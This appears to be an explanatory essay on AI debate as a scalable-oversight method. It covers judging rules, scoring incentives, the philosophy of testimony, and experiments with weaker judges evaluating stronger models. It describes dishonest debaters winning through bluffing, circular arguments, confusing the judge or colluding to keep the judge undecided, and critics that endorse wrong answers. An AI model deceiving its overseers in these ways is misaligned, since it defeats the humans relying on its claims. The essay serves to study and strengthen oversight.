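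He liked this rule at first because, early in training, whoever stays honest longer tends to win, so both debaters should learn to stay honest longer. But the rule also favours whoever says less. Suppose Alice and Bob are adding four numbers. Alice answers 64 and gives 33 and 31 as the half-sums, while Bob answers 66 and stops. Alice's half-sums only give Bob more statements to attack. The judge can't add four numbers, so she catches neither debater, and the one she already trusted wins.

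Demski illustrated this with a comic dialogue. One debater states a total and refuses to support it. The other protests that they are both supposed to break down their claims so that each can attack the other's. The first replies that the rules don't require this, and wins because the judge tends to trust whoever answers first.

Economic theory also suggests that judges can discourage speakers from arguing. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008) modelled a debate in which an audience can learn something from an argument that fails to convince it. Speakers are reluctant to argue under any rules when a failed argument reveals a lot, but when it reveals little, debates can be very informative or very uninformative depending on the rules. A debate judge who takes one bad argument as proof of dishonesty may therefore hear fewer good arguments too.

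Michael and colleagues asked their judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They decided against telling judges to punish every exposed lie as heavily as possible, because even honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether somebody lied. The judges still tended to turn strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

This sometimes misled judges. In 8% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied because they thought it would help. The researchers expect punishing exposed lies to work better as debaters become more skilled.

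### Assuming that claims could be defended

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, replied to Demski with a rule that depends on how many rounds are left. If no rounds remain, the judge makes her best guess from what the debaters have said. If *N* + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, she gives her best answer, assuming that each debater could have defended each statement in an *N*-round debate.

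In the number problem, each round is one split. With no rounds left, the judge can settle the sum of a pair by adding it. With one round left, she can settle the sum of four numbers. A debater gives her two pair-sums, and if the opponent doesn't challenge them, she assumes they would have passed her own check. With two rounds left, she can settle the sum of eight numbers by treating unchallenged sums of four in the same way.

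The general argument is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose *N* rounds are enough to settle any list of up to 2^(*N*+1) numbers. If the list is twice as long and the debate has one more round, a debater with a false total has to give at least one false half-sum. The opponent challenges it, and by assumption the remaining *N* rounds are enough to expose it. A debater with a true total can give true half-sums, which will survive any challenge. So *N* + 1 rounds are enough for the longer list.

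Christiano's rule deals with the debater who says 66 and stops. If one debater justifies a claim, and the other neither justifies the opposing claim nor challenges the justification, the first debater wins. Bob therefore has to challenge either 33 or 31, and he will lose the argument that follows.

The rule also needs to cover what happens after a challenge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019. Under the rules used then, a disagreement about a particular statement led to a shorter debate about that statement, and the judge decided the whole contest on it. This saves time, but a debater who correctly answers 64 and wrongly splits it into 34 and 30 will lose. Christiano said a later version would return to the original question and let both sides argue again, while still penalising the debater who had defended the bad claim.

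Demski doubted that debaters would always break their arguments into smaller pieces. Halving a list works because each half is shorter than the whole, so the process has to end at a pair. Other arguments may never reach anything the judge can check. For example, Bob could say that the total is 66 because the average is 8.25, and that the average is 8.25 because eight numbers add up to 66. The judge would notice a circle this small, but not one of fifty steps in a debate that lasts for ten. Bob could also keep adding new reasons until time runs out.

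Christiano replied that circular arguments shouldn't persuade a judge who follows the rule properly. With no time left, she shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all obvious to her. If any of these isn't obvious, she should remain uncertain about X and everything that depends on it. If two conflicting claims can both survive a debate of the length that remains, she should give neither much weight. This stops Bob from winning with a circular argument, but it doesn't help Alice if her true answer needs an argument just as long.

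Christiano also conceded that the assumption behind the rule is false early in training, when a sum may go unchallenged because nobody noticed the mistake. Even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He said the open research question is what she can infer from this. He didn't think the exact wording of the rule was holding up progress. In practice, OpenAI told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

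If debate works, Christiano's rule and the honest vote should eventually agree, because a judge who knows that unchallenged claims are reliable will believe them. But this agreement depends on debate working, so it can't be evidence that debate works. Demski remained sceptical of factored cognition, the idea that people can answer big questions by breaking them into small ones.

### Scoring each reply

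Demski later proposed a rule that doesn't need factored cognition. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge scores each reply as it comes, assuming nobody will defeat it later. If a reply seems to defeat the previous statement, the debater who made the reply gains one point and the other loses two. Conceding or replying unconvincingly earns no points. The debate stops at random or when nobody has anything to add.

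The penalty is larger than the reward so that a debater who has told a lie will give it up. Suppose Alice has refuted Bob's answer. Bob can concede, or he can invent a reply that fools the judge and earns him one point. Alice will refute that reply if the debate continues, and *p* is the chance that it stops first. If Bob lost one point for being refuted, his expected gain from lying would be 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, which is always positive. Because he loses two, it is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. With a 10% chance of stopping, he can expect to lose 0.8 points by lying instead of gaining 0.1.

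The calculation assumes that Alice can refute the lie to the judge's satisfaction and that Bob can't do the same to the truth. If every argument has some reply that would fool the judge, honesty is still an equilibrium, but there may be many others. Each debater can then gain one point by making the other lose two, and a debater who doesn't trust the opponent may do best to resign immediately. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, Demski added a note admitting that he had given little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game.

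The rule is also meant for a judge with a different kind of weakness, one who can follow the whole argument but is easy to mislead. She assesses each claim on its merits, so she wouldn't accept that four numbers add up to 33 merely because nobody objected. Demski suggested that when an argument is too long for her to follow, she could start further debates about the parts she can't check.

### Using how much each side could say

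A judge can also use the fact that the side that is right often has more evidence to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have historically gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists on opposite sides know every case. The politician has time to check four examples from each, but both economists can easily find four, so she can't tell from the examples alone who is right.

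The judge could announce in advance that she will be more impressed by countries whose names have seven letters. The number of letters has nothing to do with productivity, but an economist with 32 supporting cases is more likely to have some countries with seven-letter names than an economist with only eight cases.

More generally, she could rank every possible set of four examples at random, publish the ranking, and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 and only 70 to choose four from eight, so the economist with the weaker case, who has only eight examples, would win about 0.2% of the time. If each economist also knows which examples the other could cite, Heckett and Conitzer show that a more elaborate random rule can let the politician decide correctly at least 99.99% of the time.

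They also prove that leaving some verdicts partly to chance can be better than naming a definite winner for every pair of arguments. But good rules may be hard to find, because deciding whether a problem has a rule that never makes mistakes is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

The politician has to verify every example and stick to the rule she announced, even if the losing economist impresses her. The approach doesn't help with the eight numbers, because Bob can invent as many sums of four numbers as he likes and the judge can't check them.

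### Reporting a credence

A verdict that only names a winner doesn't show how sure the judge is. If she instead reports her credence in each answer, the designer can reward a debater less for a narrow win than for a clear one. The judge then needs an incentive to report her credences honestly.

A proper scoring rule gives the judge a score based on her reported credence and which answer was right, and she maximizes her expected score by reporting her true credence. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is log₂ *p*, where *p* is the credence she gave to the right answer. She scores −1 if she gave it 0.5, −0.32 if she gave it 0.8, and −6.64 if she gave it 0.01.

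Suppose she believes with credence 0.8 that the total is 64. If she reports 0.8, she can expect

0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) ≈ −0.72.

Her expected score is −0.92 if she exaggerates and reports 0.95, and −0.85 if she plays safe and reports 0.6. In general, a judge with credence *q* who reports *p* has an expected score of *q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = *q*.

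Michael and colleagues scored their judges this way and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round, so that judges would stop once another round was unlikely to teach them much. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in their answer. If the judge ended with a credence of 0.8 in Alice's answer, Alice would get −0.32 and Bob −2.32. The researchers didn't penalize debaters for long debates, because a debater who expected to lose might then argue badly to end the debate sooner.

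A debater's score isn't a proper scoring rule, since she doesn't report a belief. It rewards her for raising the judge's credence in her answer, whether or not the increase is justified. The logarithm still discourages bluffing. A bluff that leaves the judge's credence at 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half scores −1.74 on average, while leaving it at 0.5 scores −1. But the two debaters' scores add up to −2 when the judge is undecided and −4.4 when the judge's credence in one answer is 0.95, so debaters who could cooperate would have a reason to keep the judge undecided. A zero-sum reward, such as the difference between the judge's credences in the two answers, doesn't create this incentive.

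A judge is well calibrated if she is right 80% of the time when she says 80%. Michael and colleagues found that in debates between humans, their judges tended to be underconfident when their credence was below 90% and overconfident when it was above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who is right 88% of the time but always says 99% averages −0.81 under the logarithmic rule, compared with −0.53 if she says 88%.

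The scores also measure how much judges gained from listening. A judge who answers 50% at the start and leaves scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between humans, including the penalty for extra rounds. They averaged −1.20 in debates between AI systems, −1.24 with a single human consultant and −1.16 with a single AI consultant, so in those three conditions they would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start.

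Some judges ended debates too soon. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had decided after a single round, and in 8% the judge had stopped immediately after changing their mind. In both cases the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in these cases, or rewarding correct verdicts more. Rewarding correct verdicts works only where researchers know the right answer, since they need it to score a judge's credence.

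### Declining to decide

A judge with a credence of 0.5 has no good reason to pick either side. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a protocol in which the debaters train on the judge's confidence in their answers, and the judge can decline to back either side confidently if neither makes a compelling case. Michael and colleagues likewise hope that a judge who can express uncertainty will at least avoid being confidently wrong when the best arguments are too complex for her.

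The designer then has to decide how to score the debaters when the judge is undecided. Vojtech Kovarik gives the example of a debater who notices a fatal flaw in her opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. She will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but not if it means that both debaters lose.

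Draws create a different problem, because they can reward a losing debater for confusing the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Bob, who is defending 66, will lose if the judge follows the argument, so he gains a point if he confuses her enough to get a draw. Treating an undecided debate as a loss for both sides would remove his incentive, but it would also silence the debater in Kovarik's example. The designer can avoid both problems by deciding beforehand which side loses if the question stays open.

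### Burdens and standards of proof

Courts do the same. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the standard of proof determines how strong that party's case has to be. In common-law countries, a civil claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Kenton and colleagues put the burden of proof on the debater who answers the question. Their instructions for a judge who sees only Alice's solution to a mathematics problem let her use standard undergraduate facts without proof. But if she relies on an advanced result, she has to prove it completely, or the judge must mark her solution as incorrect. The judge decides what counts as advanced, and the instructions warn that Alice may cite theorems that don't exist. A correct solution can fail because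 it relies on a real but obscure theorem without proving it, a risk the researchers accept to avoid rewarding invented theorems.

Whether such a trade is sensible depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *C*_FP be the cost of accepting a false claim, a false positive, and *C*_FN the cost of rejecting a true one, a false negative. If the judge's credence in the claim is *c*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *c*) × *C*_FP, because it is false with probability 1 − *c*. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *c* × *C*_FN. She should accept when the first is smaller, which means when

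*c* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are equally bad, the threshold for accepting a claim is a probability of 0.5, which matches the usual civil standard. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

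The same reasoning shows when the judge should decline to decide. Suppose the loss is 4 for accepting a false claim, 1 for rejecting a true one, and 0.5 for declining. She should accept if her credence is above 0.875, reject if it is below 0.5, and decline in between. If the loss for declining were above 0.8, she should never decline.

In training, accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) is probably a worse mistake than rejecting a right one (a false negative). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains that false positives teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold a reward it deserved. The experiments compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at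 which they rejected right answers stayed about the same. In the other two, debate made no difference overall.

A high threshold can still be a poor training reward. Early in training, almost every answer will fall below 0.8, so a debater who raises the judge's credence from 0.2 to 0.6 earns no reward. The designer could instead base the reward on the credence itself and apply the threshold only when someone wants to act on the answer.

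The threshold also works only if the judge's credences match how often the judge is right. If a designer wants to accept only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true, a judge who says 95% but is right 88% of the time will accept too many false ones. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets the goal of having judges calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

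### Lessons from two kinds of trial

Debate resembles the adversarial trials of common-law countries, in which the parties present the evidence and the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, the judge plays a larger role in finding the facts. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) identify this as the main difference between the two systems and note that legal scholars and economists have long argued about which is better.

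Research on trials doesn't show whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedures are more accurate in general. In one economic model, each party exaggerates in its own favour, and an arbiter who hears both can average out the exaggerations. The inquisitorial procedure does better overall if the arbiter cares very little or very much about mistakes, so the adversarial procedure could do better only in between, if at all. But overall performance in the model includes the expense of producing and falsifying evidence as well as the harm from wrong decisions, so the more accurate procedure isn't always the better one.

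Psychologists have often measured what people think of the procedures instead. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, investigated why defendants and observers in earlier studies had been more satisfied with adversarial trials by putting 99 male students, who believed they were innocent, through one of four trial procedures. Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' opinions of how well a trial had served truth and justice depended heavily on the outcome in adversarial trials but not in inquisitorial ones. A designer should therefore be wary of asking people whether a debate seemed to find the truth, because they may only be reporting whether they liked the verdict.

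The designer can make a debate slightly more inquisitorial by letting the judge ask questions between rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no significant effect on accuracy from this in preliminary tests. Consultancy goes further, because it leaves all the investigating to the judge. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These judges could question only the consultant who was misleading them, whereas an investigating judge in a court can call other witnesses.

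## Deciding what the judge may take on trust

Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her wall and calls in two structural engineers. Alice says the foundations are sinking, and Bob says the plaster shrank as it dried. She can see the crack but can't do the engineering, and she has to decide whom to believe before she pays for repairs. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether she can have good reasons for trusting one engineer over the other while she remains a novice.

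A debate judge is in the same position. Her verdict rule may require her to accept whatever the opponent leaves unchallenged, but the rule doesn't give her a reason to believe it. Her two experts may also be copies of one AI model that was rewarded in training for winning, which is a difficulty the homeowner doesn't have.

### Hume and Reid on testimony

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or engineering came from other people. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that no kind of reasoning is more common than reasoning from testimony, and that human life depends on it. Most philosophers agree that we can learn from testimony. Gelfert (2018) explains in *Testimony* that they mainly disagree about how and when.

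The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one answer, reductionism, to Hume. Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. For example, she may have known a friend for years and seen for herself that he tells the truth about his pets.

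Critics object that this is too demanding. If the homeowner relies on Bill to confirm that Alice is trustworthy, she needs a reason to trust Bill, and so on, so her reasons will either go in a circle or never end. Small children learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in following his directions, although she knows almost nothing about him.

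Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher of the time, thought that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. He believed that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when to be suspicious. The usual objection is that this makes gullibility reasonable. Suppose someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It seems to be in English, and it contains a report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but no reason to believe it either.

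An AI debater is more like the aliens than the stranger in the street. Reid's presumption in favour of speakers rests on people's natural tendency to tell the truth, but training gives a debater a tendency to say whatever wins. Goldman adds that such a presumption can't help when two speakers contradict each other, because it supports both equally.

A debate judge therefore needs positive reasons to trust a debater's claims, as Hume's followers say. Such reasons are easier to get in debate than in ordinary life, where a three-year-old can't test her parents. A designer can run debates on questions with known answers and count how often the debaters' claims are true.

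### Trust without understanding

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson who relies on an expert necessarily does so blindly, although she can still gain knowledge that way. The homeowner who takes Alice's word doesn't know most of Alice's evidence, can't tell how strongly it supports the conclusion, and hasn't heard most of the objections another engineer might raise.

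Goldman accepts all this but denies that the homeowner's trust has to be blind. Even if she lacks Alice's reasons for thinking the foundations are sinking, she may have her own reasons for thinking that Alice's are good, or at least better than Bob's.

He gives the example of a woman resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. She seems justified in believing him. Then she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. She may have learned nothing about the cars, but she now has reason to stop believing him. Facts about a speaker can therefore justify trusting or distrusting him, even when the listener can't check what he says.

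### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the homeowner could use: the arguments Alice and Bob give, whether other engineers agree with them, what qualified assessors think of their competence (including credentials such as degrees), whether either has an interest or bias, and how often each has been right before. Any of these might favour one human engineer over another, but much less of this evidence can help the homeowner choose between Alice and Bob when they are copies of one model.

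A judge can't use credentials to choose between two copies of the same model. A licence can distinguish an engineer from an impostor, and a good test score can show that a model knows some engineering. But both copies have the same score, so it can give the judge a reason to hold the debate, but no reason to believe one copy over the other.

A source's interests usually matter a great deal to how far a judge should trust it. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Two debaters on opposite sides want to win equally, so neither is the less biased source. Their interests can still help the judge assess individual statements. If Bob, who blames the plaster, admits that the crack has widened since March, the judge has more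 reason to believe this from him than from Alice, because it weakens his case.

The homeowner might also ask other engineers. Goldman warns against simply counting them, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet learning that a thousand of them agree with him adds nothing. Write *H* for the claim, *X* for the first expert's belief in it and *Y* for the second's. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

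P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*).

Suppose the first expert has a 0.8 probability of saying the foundations are sinking if they are, and a 0.4 probability if they aren't. The first fraction is then 0.8/0.4 = 2, which raises a homeowner's credence from 0.5 to 0.67. If a second expert is equally reliable and works independently, the second fraction is also 2 and the homeowner's credence rises to 0.8. If the second expert always repeats the first, the second fraction is 1 and her credence stays at 0.67. A second opinion helps only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

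One copy of a model can find a mistake in another's work, so copies aren't quite like the guru's followers. But they learned from the same data and may make many of the same mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives an example from a pilot study on mathematics. One copy of a Qwen model answered 300 to a hard competition problem about 25 students and some candies, which doesn't match the official answer. Another copy reviewed the solution and called the derivation "logically sound".

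Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's answers because a question can be beyond her at one time and easy later. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack. Similarly, if Alice tells her clients which cracks will reopen after filling, they can wait and see whether she was right.

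Two copies of the same model share one track record, so the judge can't use it to decide which copy to believe. However, the designer can keep a record of debates instead of debaters. If she has run a thousand debates with known answers, she can count how often a claim was true when the opponent challenged it and how often it was true when the opponent didn't.

Arguments are the remaining kind of evidence, and Goldman describes two ways to use them. The first is for the homeowner to check the argument herself. She can measure whether the crack is wider at the top, but she can't check what Alice says about how clay soils behave. Goldman calls statements she can check exoteric and statements she can't check esoteric, and he expects experts' arguments to contain many esoteric ones. The second is to watch how well each expert responds to the other. If Alice has an answer to everything Bob says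 and Bob never answers her, Alice is probably the better engineer, and so more likely to be right. Goldman is cautious about this inference because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

The inference fails when the debaters are copies of each other, since neither is the better engineer. But a different inference may work. If two equally capable debaters argue and only one can answer the other's points, perhaps that one had the easier side to defend, and the true side is often easier. It isn't always, because a false answer may have a simple argument in its favour while the objection to it takes an hour to explain. The record of past debates can show how often the true side has the advantage.

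*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's whole approach. It describes two ways a layperson can decide between experts who disagree. She can try to settle the issue herself, which is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Or she can assess the experts' reliability, as Goldman recommends, but the paper questions whether this works either. People who work on debate have pursued both methods, using an opposing debater to help the judge.

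### Understanding the answer or relying on the opponent

Bowman wants the judge to settle the issue herself. He hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, a human has fully understood why it is correct, using the AI systems as tools and deferring to them very little. Debaters should support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or code she can run.

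This is why his judge should stay at 50–50 unless Alice has made a complete case, even if she has answered every one of Bob's points.

His version of debate has two safeguards, which he admits are partly redundant. The judge won't decide until she has seen a fully satisfactory argument, and an opponent criticises whatever she might be relying on. He wants both because a judge who checked arguments without an opponent's help would need almost infallible reasoning.

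If the opponent fails to catch an error, Bowman expects the judge's own checking to be enough. An audience member asked him what would happen if both AI systems lacked the right theory, so that one system's argument looked right and the other found nothing wrong with it. Bowman replied that the judge has to check everything, including whether the evidence comes from its stated source and whether the logic is sound. He expects that a successful case will often be close to a proof, which could make debates very long and expensive.

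For some questions, even the simplest argument for the right answer may be too complex for any human judge, for example because it has to go through an exponential number of cases. Bowman says his approach fails on these questions. He notes that the original debate proposal aims to answer them. It can do so only by letting the judge rely on claims she hasn't checked.

In the number problem, for example, the judge took Alice's word for six of the eight numbers because Bob would have attacked a false sum. This is a positive reason of the sort Hume's followers want, and it doesn't require Alice to be honest. But it is only as strong as Bob's ability to find an error and explain it.

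### What an opponent's silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the judge can learn from the lack of a rebuttal. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim. From past debates, she knows that opponents convincingly rebut 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If nobody rebuts this claim, her credence should become

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

If opponents catch only 30% of false claims, the chance that a false claim goes unchallenged is 0.7 instead of 0.2. The judge's credence then rises only to 0.56, so she learns very little from the opponent's silence.

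In general, if opponents convincingly rebut a share *f* of false claims and a share *t* of true ones, the lack of a rebuttal multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − *t*) / (1 − *f*). The table keeps *t* at 10% and the starting credence at 0.5. The last column is for an argument that requires ten such claims to all be true, assuming the claims are independent.

| False claims that opponents rebut | Credence in one unrebutted claim | Chance that all ten are true |
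|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 13% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 58% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 90% |

An opponent who catches four out of five lies is useful when the debate is about a single point. In a long argument, the opponent needs to catch a much larger share, unless the judge checks some of the steps herself or has good reason to believe them before the debate starts.

The calculation also assumes that the opponent had a chance to reply. If Alice makes ten claims and Bob has room to attack only one, he'll pick the one he expects to win on, so the judge can infer little from his silence about the other nine. The same is true of anything Alice says in the last speech, because Bob can't reply to it.

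The rates count only rebuttals that convince this particular judge. If Bob finds the flaw but she can't follow his explanation, the false claim survives as if he had missed it. A weak judge should therefore learn less from an unrebutted claim than a strong judge with the same debaters.

Like any sign of honesty, an opponent's silence can change in meaning as training improves the debaters. It becomes more informative if they get better at finding false claims and less informative if they get better at attacking true ones, so the designer has to keep measuring how often they challenge each kind. For some arguments, the opponent may be unable to find the flaw, and stronger incentives won't help.

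### An experiment on trusting a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested when a judge benefits from a critic. A proposer answered a question, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic didn't have to oppose the proposer, and both could win.

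The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and answer, so the experiment tested a gap in skill, unlike experiments in which only the debaters can read the relevant passage. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

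The consultancy used for comparison was milder than the version with assigned answers, because the consultant always defended an answer it had chosen.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy because a judge can have high accuracy without catching any mistakes. If 74% of answers are right, a judge who approves every answer is 74% accurate. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge rejects with the share of her rejections that are correct. The score for right answers does the same with her approvals. The judge who approves everything gets 0 for wrong answers and 0.85 for right ones, so her macro-F1 is about 0.43.

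The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as running through the code, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
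| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the first three pairings, where debate helped, and failed in the other two.

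One condition is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

A further test supports this condition. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic while the debate score hardly changed.

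The other condition is that the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own checking when it heard only the proposer, but once a critic joined, it mostly summarised what the two debaters had said.

Two programming problems show the difference. In the first, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge re-ran the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, which neither debater had tested. The program did not reject this input, although three nodes need a total of at least 5, so the judge rejected the program.

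In the other problem, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input but wrongly said that the program printed 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with a confidence of 0.99.

Judges can't simply defer to the critic either. One critic forgot a step while tracing a correct program and so rejected it. When the proposer pointed out the mistake, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. On programming problems, critics objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of all debates. On the puzzles, they did so in less than 2%, perhaps because a false objection is harder to make plausible when the judge can compare it with several worked examples.

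The published counts also indicate how much a critic's agreement should raise the judge's credence in an answer. The Gemini critic objected to about 78% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, while the gpt-oss critic objected to only 47% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. If the judge starts at a credence of 0.5, agreement from the Gemini critic would justify raising it to 0.82, and agreement from the gpt-oss critic would justify only 0.64. These critics were free to agree and had no training in debate, so an opponent rewarded for every objection could have quite different rates.

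A reviewer examined cases where the Gemini, Opus, gpt-oss and larger Qwen critics had endorsed a wrong answer. In 85% to 100% of them, the critic had accepted the proposer's approach and checked the answer only within it. This is a particular danger when the critic is a copy of the proposer, because it may tend toward the same mistaken approach.

Elasky and colleagues also stopped some debates after the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time and was about equally accurate. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to approval, without improving the score. Stopping after one critique cut the cost for Opus from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle.

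This doesn't show that replies are useless in general. The theoretical case for long debates concerns arguments too big for the judge to check, but in this experiment a good first objection often gave the judge something it could test immediately. The experiment also measured only verdicts, not whether the chance to reply would improve the debaters during training.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. It may also have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairings. The figures for how often judges checked come from a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, and no human has confirmed its ratings. The drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large for reviewer error to explain, but such error might account for smaller differences.

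The size of the gains also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to work through an example themselves and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. For the 35B Qwen judge, removing these and similar instructions improved consultancy so much that debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. The instructions to be sceptical seem to have encouraged this judge to invent faults. In one debate, it rejected a correct program because of a bug that the line above prevented, although both debaters had described the program correctly. For the gpt-oss judge, removing the same instructions lowered the scores, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

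### A briefing for judges

Before using debate, the designer should test whether the critic is better than the judge alone on a sample of questions with known answers. She should also count how often opponents rebut true claims and how often they rebut false ones, and give the judge both rates. After testing the wording on the judge who will use it, she could give that judge instructions like these.

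1. Read the question before the answers, and write down what a correct answer would have to satisfy. Check the answers against this list, not only against the approach a debater has chosen.
2. List the claims that each answer depends on. Mark which ones you have checked, which the opponent has conceded, which the opponent has attacked and which nobody has discussed.
3. Turn each objection into a test. If Alice says that the program fails when the input is 0, try 0. Her confidence isn't evidence that it fails, and Bob's denial isn't evidence that it works.
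4. Try at least one case that neither debater has suggested. If you find a fault that nobody mentioned, check it again before you rely on it.
5. Trust an unrebutted claim only as far as the measured rates justify, and only if the opponent had room to reply. The more such claims an answer needs, the more of them you should check yourself.
6. Don't treat agreement between copies of a model as independent confirmation, and don't give credit for fluency or speed.
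7. Name the check that best separates the two answers. If you can't carry it out, say so and keep your credence close to where it started, even if one debater argued much better.

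## Rules for debaters that make false claims easier to catch

A judge can turn an objection into a test only if the debaters have made claims definite enough to test. Barnes and colleagues found at OpenAI in 2019 that people often avoid making such claims when they can argue however they like. In their experiments, people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who didn't, and the researchers kept changing the rules as the dishonest side found new ways to win.

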